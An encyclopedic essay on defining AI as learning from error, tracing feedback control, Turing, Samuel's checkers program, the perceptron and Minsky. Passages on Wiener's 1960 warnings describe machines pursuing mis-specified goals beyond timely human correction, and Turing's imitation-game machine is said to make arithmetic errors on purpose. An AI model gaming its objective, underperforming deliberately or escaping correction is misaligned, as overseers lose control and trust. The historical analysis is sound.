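# Defining artificial intelligence as machines that learn from error

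## What it means to say that a machine learns from error

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as diagnosing an illness, translating a letter or playing chess. Researchers, philosophers and lawmakers have proposed many more precise definitions, but Schuett, in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, found none that is generally accepted. One of the shortest defines AI as a machine's ability to learn from its errors. The American computer scientist Roger Schank held a version of this view in the 1980s, when he refused to call programs AI if they did not learn.

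Each word in that definition can be read in several ways. "Machine" may mean software alone, or software together with its stored files and the people who maintain it. "Learn" may mean correcting what one is doing now, or doing better next time. "From" does not specify who notices the error or who repairs it. "Error" covers both a room that is two degrees too cold and a letter its recipient found rude.

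Five systems show how much hangs on these choices:

- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer.
- A benefits calculator works out what each claimant should receive, using rules about income and family size that officials and programmers wrote.
- A spam filter sorts incoming mail. Every night its operator's software retrains it on the messages that users moved into or out of the spam folder.
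- A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its predictions) no longer change, so engineers call it a frozen model.
- The same frozen model has a notes file, which it rereads before each task and edits afterwards.

### What counts as an error, and who supplies it

An error is a departure from some standard. For the thermostat, that standard is the temperature the householder sets on the dial. If the target is *r* and the sensor reads *y*, the error is *e* = *r* − *y*. *A Model-Based Fuzzy Control Approach to Achieving Adaptation with Contextual Uncertainties* (2017) describes a feedback loop as adjusting the input according to this measured error to keep the output near the target. Once the dial is set, the loop needs no human judgment.

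The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter as their example of supervised learning, in which people attach the correct answer, or label, to each training example. The filter makes an error when its answer differs from a person's. If users mark a newsletter as spam because they are tired of it, the filter's error signal (whatever marks an output as wrong) treats that label as correct.

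Language models get most of their error signal from text. The developer hides the next word, the model assigns a probability to each candidate, and the penalty is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. People choose the text but don't have to grade the predictions. Where the text contains a falsehood, a model that predicts the true continuation gets a larger penalty than one that predicts the falsehood.

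An error can also be an outcome that someone dislikes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that developers design to be high when things go well. A low reward indicates that an attempt was bad, but not what a good one would have looked like.

The benefits calculator receives none of these signals. If the programmers typed in the wrong income limit, the calculator would underpay people while following its rules perfectly. The limit would be wrong only because it differs from the one in the statute. A claimant may discover the mistake and appeal, but the program has no way to receive the appeal as input.

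### Correcting an output and changing a rule

A thermostat responds to errors, but few people would say that it learns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this example to argue that responding to errors doesn't prove learning, because the thermostat's control rule may stay fixed. With a fixed rule, the thermostat responds to the same error in the same way, however many errors it has already corrected.

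A controller somewhat finer than an on-off switch supplies heat *u* in proportion to the gap *e*, so that *u* = *K* × *e*. The gain, *K*, sets how strongly the controller reacts. Feedback control changes *u* but not *K*. *Control across scales* (2025) distinguishes this from adaptive control, which also adjusts internal parameters such as *K* when the system or its surroundings change. Suppose the room overshoots its target every morning and a second routine lowers *K* slightly each time. The system now uses the error both to shrink today's gap and to change how the controller will handle tomorrow's. *Autonomous Learning by Dynamical Systems with Inertial or Delayed Feedbacks* (2016) treats the second effect as learning, a process in which the gap between actual and target performance modifies the structure of the system itself.

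One product can contain both a part that learns from error and a part that doesn't. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) describes a cloud computing service that adds or removes resources as its workload changes. A feedback loop makes the adjustments, and a machine learner inside the loop may predict the workload. The predictor can learn from its failed predictions while the rule for adding resources stays as its programmers wrote it.

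Changing a rule is also harder than correcting an output, because an error seldom determines which new rule should replace the old one. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* gives an example with ID3, a program that sorts objects into classes. After a single example, a small red square labelled "pretty", ID3 classes every object as pretty. When it is then given a large black square labelled "ugly", it adopts a new rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. Size would have separated the two squares just as well, so the choice of colour was arbitrary. ID3's designers had built in a preference for the smallest set of tests that fits the examples, but colour and size tied on that measure.

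Researchers also disagree about which changes count as learning. *On Rationality and Learning* (Doyle, 1988) compares several definitions. Herbert Simon's required a change that lets the system do the same task, or a similar one, better next time. Ryszard Michalski's required only that the system build or modify representations of what it experiences. Doyle thought Michalski's definition was a serious mistake because it would count memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees, which wastes memory for most purposes. He wanted the change to be rational given the learner's beliefs and preferences.

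Dietterich's knowledge-based test counts a system as learning if an outside input makes it behave differently than it would have without that input. A program that only gets faster at something it could already do has not learned. A simple database does learn by this test. If it already holds the rule that all men are mortal, adding the fact that Homer is a man lets it answer that Homer is mortal, which it could not do before. The database had made no mistake and only lacked a fact, so some learning has nothing to do with error.

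Taken literally, Dietterich's test would count a thermostat as learning too, since a cold reading changes what it does. To exclude the thermostat, we have to ask whether the change lasts, which is a matter of degree. Many ordinary controllers keep a running total of past error and act on it. Their rule is fixed, but the stored total changes how they respond, and it is hard to say how they differ in principle from a frozen model with a very short notes file.

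### Three times at which learning can happen

Most present-day systems learn during training, before release. Developers repeatedly run the model on examples, measure its errors and adjust its parameters slightly to reduce them. The European Commission therefore distinguishes a system's building phase from its use phase and accepts that a feature may be present in only one of them. A frozen language model is an extreme case, because error shaped nearly everything about it during training but the errors it makes in use do not change its parameters.

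It can still do better at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. A user asks for a translation and complains that it is too formal, and the second attempt is better because the complaint is now part of the text from which the model predicts its reply. This is learning in context. In a new conversation the improvement is gone. (Much of what researchers call in-context learning involves no error at all: the user just puts a few worked examples in front of the request.)

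Researchers disagree about whether this is learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a new type of learning alongside supervised and reinforcement learning, because a few examples are often enough for good results. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that a model with fixed parameters does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense, and offers pattern completion as one interpretation of what happens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that the examples activate knowledge the model acquired in training. If the training data contained no Inuktitut, the model will translate Inuktitut badly however the request is worded, which is good evidence that the underlying ability comes from training. The prompt can still supply new information that was in no training text, such as the fact that a particular user dislikes formal prose.

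A system that learns after deployment undergoes a lasting change while in use. The spam filter changes its parameters. This is harder for larger models because, as *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains, it requires training infrastructure, new training may wipe out old abilities, and every update needs a fresh safety evaluation. Using a notes file is easier. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) applies the term "continual learning" to a system that revises its written skills while the model stays frozen. It also warns that a lesson from one kind of programming bug can later turn up in the instructions for a different kind.

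*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that almost literally learns from error. After a success, the system only updates the score of the skill file it used. After a failure, one routine tries to identify the file most responsible, and another rewrites that file, or replaces it if its success rate has fallen too low. An automatic test can then cancel the change.

Tablan and colleagues measured how much such a memory helps. Their agent handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, it could write a rule to an external memory. In one condition, it was told only whether the attempt was right or wrong. In another, it also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the memory, 10.3% with the memory and right-or-wrong feedback,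 and 17.0% when it also received the verified actions.

Tablan and colleagues argue that the store did more than cache answers, because its rules describe situations, the simulated customer varies from one conversation to the next, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when given the rules Mistral had written. These are fair points, but on the first attempt at each task, the agents with a memory did only about as well as the agent without one (five and nine successes against six), even though for the later tasks the store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. The gain came from repeating the same tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. They did not test new types of task, they ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. The experiment is decent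 evidence that a frozen model with a store can stop repeating particular mistakes, but it only weakly supports any broader claim.

### The five systems sorted

Before sorting the five, we have to decide what each system includes. Dietterich defines a system as everything inside a chosen boundary. If the boundary contains only the language model, the notes file is just more input and nothing has learned, but if it also contains the file, the system has changed and will act differently tomorrow. Sienicki and Sienicki prefer the wider boundary for judging risk, and often include the tools and access rights as well as the memory.

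The wide boundary makes it harder to say whether the benefits calculator learns when programmers find and correct the wrong income limit. *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?* rules this out as learning, because a person who replaces one system with another has not made the old one learn. But if the boundary is drawn around the whole benefits office, including the programmers, the system inside it does learn from its mistakes. The spam filter is similar in that people set up its nightly retraining, but they do not choose what it will change, as the calculator's programmers do.

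The table puts the notes file inside the system and leaves the programmers outside.

| System | Responds to errors while in use | Error shaped its parameters in training | Improves within a session | Changes its parameters after release | Changes its parameters or stored memory after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Benefits calculator | No | No | No | No | No |
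| Retrained spam filter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen model with notes file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A different set of systems qualifies under each column. Only the spam filter meets the strictest interpretation, which requires lasting change in the parameters after release. Under that interpretation, a program that sorts mail counts as intelligent, but one that can write essays and computer code does not. Adding a text file, without changing the model, changes the language model's entry in the last column from "no" to "yes".

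### Three jobs for a definition

Which column to use depends on what the definition is for. A definition can report how people use a word, as a dictionary does. People in 2026 readily call frozen language models AI, so a definition that requires learning after release is wrong as a report of usage. It also matters whether the definition is of a discipline or a system, since Schuett observes that definitions of AI include both. A discipline can study learning even if many of its products never learn anything.

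A definition can also set a research goal. Someone who says that real AI must learn may know that others use the term differently, and may be urging them to work on something else. Common usage does not refute such a definition, which should be judged by whether the work it recommends turns out to be worth doing. Doyle thought the choice of definition mattered because the attention of a field without a unifying concept of learning may drift to topics of little relevance or poor prospects, though the field can still make progress.

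A definition's third job is to set the scope of a law. Schuett precisely defines two standard faults in such definitions. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should have covered. (The same terms apply to the other two jobs, where the definition is judged against usage or the research goal.) New York City ran into the first fault after it set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets, according to *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022).

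Schuett's example of the second fault is a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. Defining AI as a system that achieves its goals would exclude the car because it fails, even though that failure is the reason to regulate it. Defining AI as machines that learn from error creates the same problem, since it would exclude a system that receives corrections but does not improve. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by making learning after deployment optional. If a law is meant to protect people from wrong automated decisions, every column of the table is under-inclusive, because they all exclude the benefits calculator, where one mistyped income limit can cause thousands of claimants to be underpaid.

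## 1943 to 1960: feedback, fallible machines and the first learning programs

### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to the idea that purposeful systems act to reduce the gap between the current state and a goal. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth used this idea to define purpose in a way that applied equally to animals and machines.

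Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call an action purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its hands do not move towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully. Like a thermostat, it works by negative feedback. Signals from the target hold back any movement that would carry the torpedo too far.

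Feedback can also make errors grow. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that chases a moving light, turns too far, gets a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further the other way. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. Suppose a machine starts 8 units from its goal and at each step moves back by *K* times its error. With *K* = 0.5, its successive errors are 8, 4, 2 and 1. With *K* = 2.5, each correction is in the right direction but too large, so the errors are 8, −12, 18 and −27.

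One difficulty with the definition is that Rosenblueth and colleagues think all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal. A man can search his house for keys he left at the office, and the keys send him no signals. His belief about where they are guides him, but Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately consider only inputs and outputs in their 1943 paper and leave out internal organisation.

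The paper says little about learning. With the parts then available, an engineer could build a robot faster and stronger than the animal it resembled, but the robot's learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". Even so, the idea of feedback spread quickly. Wiener named the new field cybernetics in a 1948 book, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that its founding meetings began because Wiener and his friends had applied feedback to every problem of regulation "from steam engines to human societies". Defining intelligence as regulation by feedback would be far too broad, because it would include thermostats.

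In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that went further than the thermostat. It consisted of four boxes, each with a magnet that swung on a pivot. Each magnet's position determined the current that its box sent to all four boxes, including its own, so a push on one magnet disturbed them all. While the magnets stayed near the middle, the homeostat was an ordinary feedback system. If one swung outside its range, a switch in its box stepped to the next of 25 positions, replacing some of the box's electrical settings with others that Ashby had picked at random. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and the machine kept switching until it reached one that held the magnets steady.

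Ashby could train the homeostat by punishment. He moved one magnet and watched how a second responded. If it moved in a direction he had forbidden, he forced a third magnet out of its range, which made that magnet's switch change the machine's settings. After a few rounds, the second magnet moved in the permitted direction.

The homeostat therefore made lasting changes to its own rule in response to error, which a thermostat cannot do. But the error indicated only that the present settings were bad, and the machine chose the next ones at random. If a machine has ten parts, each with an even chance of being right, and all ten must be right at once, it needs 1,024 tries on average. With twenty parts it needs over a million. Each new setting also replaced the old one, so if an earlier disturbance came back, the machine had to start searching again.

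### Turing on mistakes

In 1946 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote to Ashby that a general-purpose computer could try variations of behaviour and keep or reject them, so there was no need to build a special machine. He was then designing such a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He described it in a February 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004).

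A computer of this kind keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can alter them. Turing imagined a machine whose instructions had changed beyond recognition after it had run for some time, but which still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and thought we would have to regard it as showing intelligence. He expected it would be easy to write rules that beat an average chess player, but did not consider such a victory very significant. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

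Turing then had to answer an objection from logic. He and other logicians had proved that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give no answer. The objection was that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof, and so should eventually succeed where the machine cannot. Turing replied that mathematicians make blunders while trying out new methods, that we don't hold these blunders against them, and that machines deserve the same fair play. In his words, "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

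The theorems support a narrower claim, that no machine can always answer and always be right. A machine could stay infallible by admitting that it cannot settle some formulas, which is not obviously less intelligent than guessing. Fallibility is not evidence of intelligence either, since a tossed coin always gives an answer and is wrong half the time. Turing's argument does show that proving machines must sometimes fail is not enough to prove them unintelligent.

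Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, has a better example of how mistakes are connected to intelligence. A teacher asks the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, later a great mathematician, to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss sees that the numbers rise in equal steps, uses the formula for such sums and immediately writes down 483. After several sums like this, the teacher sets one that starts 23 + 34 + 45 and ends at 199, but its ninth number is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might not notice this and might write 1,887, when the right answer is 1,888. A duller child who added the numbers one at a time would be less likely to make this mistake. Gauss makes it because he relies on a pattern he has seen in part of the data, which is also why he is quick.

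### The wrong answer to a sum

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Jack Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing*, denies that this was a definition of thinking. Turing called it a criterion and accepted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. Such a machine could lose the game, so passing may be sufficient for thinking but is not necessary.

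One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about thirty seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the mistake there. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that an interrogator could easily identify a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic. He answers that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, and that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a bad choice of which mistake to make.

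Turing thought that people who said machines cannot make mistakes were confusing two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that stops the machine from working as designed. Mathematicians usually discuss idealised machines, which by definition cannot have such faults. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine outputs a false statement. A machine in perfect working order can make errors of conclusion, for instance by typing "0 = 1" repeatedly or by drawing a general conclusion from too few cases.

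By this test 105621 is an error of conclusion, since it is false, but it is also a good move in the game. If a teacher corrected the machine whenever its arithmetic was wrong, it would learn to answer 105721. If the teacher instead corrected it whenever an interrogator identified it as a machine, it might learn to answer 105621. The learning criterion and the human-likeness criterion can therefore conflict, because a machine that learns from its arithmetic errors will become less like a person doing sums by hand.

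Turing also expected machines to make genuine mistakes. He argued that the processes a machine has learnt do not give completely certain results, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. This is more plausible for learning in general than for each thing learnt, since a machine can learn long addition and then carry it out perfectly. However, a machine that is always open to correction has to treat what it has learnt as provisional, and some of it will be wrong.

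### Teaching with pleasure and pain

Turing wanted to teach machines partly for practical reasons. He thought a machine would need at most about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write that much, even if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program that resembled a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then to educate it. The experimenter could try different child machines and keep the ones that learnt best. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who understood a weakness could choose a change to fix it.

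The 1948 report describes a machine of this sort, which Turing worked through on paper. At any moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of situations, and a table determines what it does in each and which situation comes next. Many entries in the table start out blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it picks one of two options at random and records the choice tentatively, so that it will choose the same way next time. A pleasure signal makes all the tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal erases them.

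He describes a short run of a machine with five situations. Its random choices sent it back and forth between situations 3 and 1, so it kept alternating between actions B and A. The cycle stopped when a pain signal erased those choices and the machine drew new ones.

A pain signal does not single out the entry responsible, so it erases good choices along with bad ones, and the teacher has to make up for this. With a larger machine that also had an external memory, Turing first applied pain continuously, so that no entry could become fixed, and watched for some thousands of steps until he had worked out what the table looked like. He then decided on paper how each blank should be filled, which solved the whole problem before the machine had learned any of it. After that he let the machine run, rewarding the choices that agreed with his plan and punishing the others. This turned it into a universal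 machine, which can carry out any computation described to it, within the limits of its memory. Turing found the method "perhaps a little disappointing", because nobody would teach a child like that.

By 1950 Turing had a general argument about the limits of training by reward and punishment. If the teacher can communicate only by these signals, the pupil cannot receive more binary digits, or bits, of information than there are signals, because each signal is one of two possibilities and so carries at most one bit. Turing pictures a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". A teacher could read the first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", aloud in two seconds. Discovering its 27 letters by questions would take about 127 answers, because picking one letter out of 26 takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. Guessing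 from the patterns of English would reduce the number.

Turing concluded that a learning machine also needs "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher can give it facts and orders in some language. Reward and punishment might be enough to teach the machine to obey those orders, and the teacher could then do most of the teaching in that language. This counts against any definition of AI as learning from error alone, since on Turing's account an intelligent machine will learn much of what it knows by being told.

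He also noticed a drawback, which is that the teacher of a learning machine will often know little about what is going on inside it, although the teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone programming an ordinary calculation, by contrast, tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

### The name "artificial intelligence"

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal that the mathematician John McCarthy wrote in 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can describe every aspect of learning, or any other feature of intelligence, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Learning is the only feature they named there, but they treated it as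 one among several. The proposal then defines the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a human being. A machine could meet this human-likeness criterion without learning anything.

According to a short paragraph on self-improvement in the list of topics, a truly intelligent machine will probably carry out activities best described as improving itself, some schemes for this exist, and researchers could also study the question abstractly. Minsky wrote in his individual statement that it was not difficult to design a machine that learns by trial and error, given a criterion of success and failure. He thought that such a machine would progress through a complicated environment only very slowly unless it could also form abstractions from what it sensed. The homeostat and Turing's pencil-and-ink machine both had this problem.

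McCarthy later explained that he had invented the proposal's term, "artificial intelligence", partly to avoid the word "cybernetics". He thought researchers in cybernetics were wrong to concentrate on analogue feedback, in which continuously varying currents or positions carry the signal, when digital computers could manipulate symbols. He also did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. His reasons involved both scientific judgment and academic politics, but the new name had a lasting effect on what people took the subject to be. Work on error and feedback went on under other names, and researchers could now do AI without making learning central to it.

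### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who took part in the Dartmouth meeting, already had a checkers (draughts) program that learned, which he described in a 1959 paper. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum, *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, in which each *f* measured a feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. The program then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best moves.

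Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In rote learning, it stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If a later three-move search reached a stored position whose score also came from a three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

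His other method changed the weights. The program scored the current position directly, then scored it again by looking ahead. The second score should be more accurate because it takes later moves into account, so the program treated the difference between the two as the error in the first. If the first score was too low, the program increased the weights of features that had counted in the position's favor and reduced the weights of those that had counted against it. The program used 16 of Samuel's 38 features at a time and replaced those that proved least useful. One copy of the program learned while playing against another with fixed weights, and when the learner won, the opponent took over its weights.

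This improved on erasing every recent choice, because the program could estimate which features were to blame. It also needed no teacher to mark its moves. But the error it reduced was the difference between two of its own estimates, so a program that scored every position as zero would have no error to learn from, however badly it played. Samuel guarded against this by giving a large, fixed weight to being ahead in pieces, which usually goes with winning. Even so, the program sometimes got worse during long runs of self-play, and Samuel had to set its largest weight back to zero before it would improve again.

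Samuel, who was not a very good player, reported that after eight or ten hours of play the program had learned to beat him. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong amateur, and newspapers gave the win a lot of attention. Nealey won the rematch the next year with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program was still far below the best players, losing all eight of its games against two leading contenders for the world championship.

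### The perceptron and its mistakes

Samuel had to choose his features by hand and adjust the learning procedure by judgment. Meanwhile, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory was studying a simpler learner he called the perceptron as a model of how a brain might come to recognise things. At a demonstration in 1958, a computer simulation of the perceptron took about fifty attempts to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

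In its standard modern form, the perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive it gives one answer, which we can write as +1, and if the total is negative it gives the other, −1. Its weights change only when it makes a mistake. It then multiplies the input by the correct label and adds the result to the weights:

**w** ← **w** + *y***x**

Here **w** is the list of weights, **x** the list of inputs and *y* the label. Suppose each card has two inputs, the amounts of ink on its left and right sides. Card A has inputs (2, 1) and the label +1, for "left". Card B has inputs (1, 2) and the label −1, for "right". The weights start at zero, and a total of zero counts as a mistake.

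| Card shown | Weights before | Total | Correct label | Result | Weights after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | Mistake | (2, 1) |
| B (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | −1 | Mistake | (1, −1) |
| A (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | +1 | Correct | (1, −1) |
| B (1, 2) | (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | Correct | (1, −1) |

After two mistakes, the perceptron's rule is to subtract the ink on the right from the ink on the left. It will also classify new cards correctly, such as (5, 3), if the right answer is always the side with more ink. The label carries only one bit, like Turing's pleasure and pain signals, but the perceptron combines it with the input, so the weights on the strongest inputs change the most.

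In 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff published a proof of a limit on how many mistakes this rule can make. The proof assumes that some weights of total length 1 classify every example correctly, with each example's weighted total at least γ away from zero. The perceptron then makes at most (*R*/γ)² mistakes, where *R* is the length of the longest input, treated as an arrow from the origin. The limit holds even though the perceptron is not given the ideal weights.

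In the proof, each mistake moves the perceptron's weights at least γ further in the direction of the ideal weights, so after *k* mistakes they have moved at least *k*γ in that direction. But each mistake adds at most *R*² to the square of the weights' length, because the perceptron corrects itself only when its current total has the wrong sign or is zero. After *k* mistakes, their length is therefore at most √*k* × *R*. The weights cannot have moved further in one direction than their whole length, so *k*γ ≤ √*k* × *R*, which gives *k* ≤ (*R*/γ)².

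If *R* = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron will make no more than 100 mistakes, even if it is given a billion examples. If γ is 0.05, the limit rises to 400. For the two cards, *R*² is 5 and γ² is ½, so the limit is 10, and the perceptron made two mistakes. The limit does not depend on the order of the examples or the number of inputs.

This was the first case in which "learns from its errors" meant something provable, but the proof depends on the strong assumption that ideal weights exist. If a teacher labels the same card "left" on some days and "right" on others, no weights can satisfy both labels and the mistakes never end. The mistakes also never end if the correct answer is "exactly one side has a mark", because no weighted sum separates those cards from the rest, even with an adjustable threshold. (Copeland points out in *The Essential Turing* that one of the networks Turing designed in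 1948 could not compute this function either.) The theorem limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen. Someone who does not know γ cannot tell whether the perceptron has made its last mistake, and the next one could come after a million correct answers. The theorem also counts every mistake equally, however serious it is.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (May 1960), Wiener used the checkers program as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. He wrote that the program could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours, and that people who had played against it thought it showed originality. He rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. When a machine learns, its designer no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. People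 might eventually work those steps out, but their criticism could come long after the machine had finished.

Wiener was applying his 1943 idea of feedback to the people in charge of machines. Human control of a machine is a feedback loop, so it needs information as well as the power to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it. Wiener gives the example of an automatic bottle factory instructed to maximise production. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learnt that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

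Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before the machine had seen enough of them. It would have to practise on war games, and if the game's rules for winning differed from what its country really wanted, it might win the game at the cost of national survival. Wiener advised that before we start a machine too fast to interrupt, we should be sure its purpose is the one we really want.

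Samuel replied in *Science* that September with a piece subtitled *A Refutation*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or even design a better machine, but only if someone had told it how. He saw an unbridgeable gap between a machine carrying out human wishes in ever more elaborate ways and a machine developing a will of its own.

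Samuel was right that losing a game to a program is not the same as losing control of it. He stopped his program between games, read its weights and changed them. Wiener confused being unable to predict a machine's moves with being unable to stop it. He also had no example of a learning machine that had done serious harm.

But Samuel's main argument does not address Wiener's. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Everything a program does follows from its instructions and data, but the programmer may still not know what it will do. Turing had already called it a fallacy to assume that a mind immediately sees all the consequences of a fact it is given. Samuel wanted his program to learn its weights because he did not know what they should be, and it was still following his instructions when it got worse in self-play.

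Not all of Wiener's examples support a warning about learning. A bottle factory with a fixed program would overproduce just as badly. Speed is a separate danger, but six months is enough time for a person to react. The owner's mistake was to set the wrong target and then fail to count the bottles. A wrong purpose is dangerous whether or not the machine learns, as many later programs that scored well on the wrong objective have shown.

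Learning matters more in the case of the war machine. Officers who wrote its rules by hand would probably leave out strategies that destroyed their own country, without stating that they had done so. A program that searches for whatever wins the most points would not automatically exclude them. It learns only from the errors that its scoring system registers, so if the game takes no points away for the loss of a city, that loss does not count as an error, and further practice would only make the program better at winning on points.

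Wiener did not explain how to check that people had given a machine the right purpose. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness", saying that some people were so impressed by the word "machine" that they did not ask what machines could and could not do. More effort would have helped the owner of the bottle factory, who could have looked in his warehouse. It may not be enough for the war machine, since only a war could fully test its purpose.

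## 1961 to 1991: whether a program that does not learn is AI

### Doing what would take intelligence in a person

Most programs called AI in the thirty years after Wiener and Samuel's exchange did not learn, and the best-known definition of the period did not require them to. In his 1968 book *Semantic Information Processing*, Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Samuel had already used a similar formula for learning in his 1959 paper. Its first sentence, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes, is about making a computer behave in a way that we would describe as learning in people or animals.

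Minsky's definition concerns only the task. It covers a benefits calculator whose programmers wrote every rule, since a clerk needs intelligence to work out the same payments. It arguably covers a pocket calculator too, because a child needs some intelligence to do long division. The definition also leaves intelligence unexplained. Minsky had admitted in his 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, that there was no generally accepted theory of it.

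The survey divides the field into five problems: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. If a program can check answers, it can in principle solve a problem by trying every possibility, but chess has about 10¹²⁰ of them. Learning helps by directing the search according to earlier experience. (Dietterich counts a program that only reaches the same answers sooner as a learning system, but not as one that gains knowledge. In chess, a fast enough search may be the difference between an answer and none.)

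Minsky expected more from planning than from simple learning systems, which he thought were useful only in situations that recur. If each step of a problem offers ten choices and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. If the program first finds four evenly spaced intermediate goals, it has five searches of four steps each, or 5 × 10⁴ sequences in total.

He also doubted that a machine could master hard problems by correcting itself a little at a time. He wrote that in such problems a small change to a parameter usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one, so a machine that takes small steps wanders without learning which way to go. Language models largely avoid this difficulty because their penalty, −ln *p*, changes smoothly with the parameters, so even a bad prediction gives a direction for adjusting them.

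### Symbol systems and thinking aloud

In a 1975 lecture, published in 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into larger structures, and can create, copy, change and destroy those structures. The symbols can stand for things in the world or for operations that the machine carries out. Such a system can learn, because it can change its own structures, but their hypothesis does not make learning a condition of intelligence. It also does not distinguish intelligent programs from others, since any ordinary computer is a symbol system whatever it is running.

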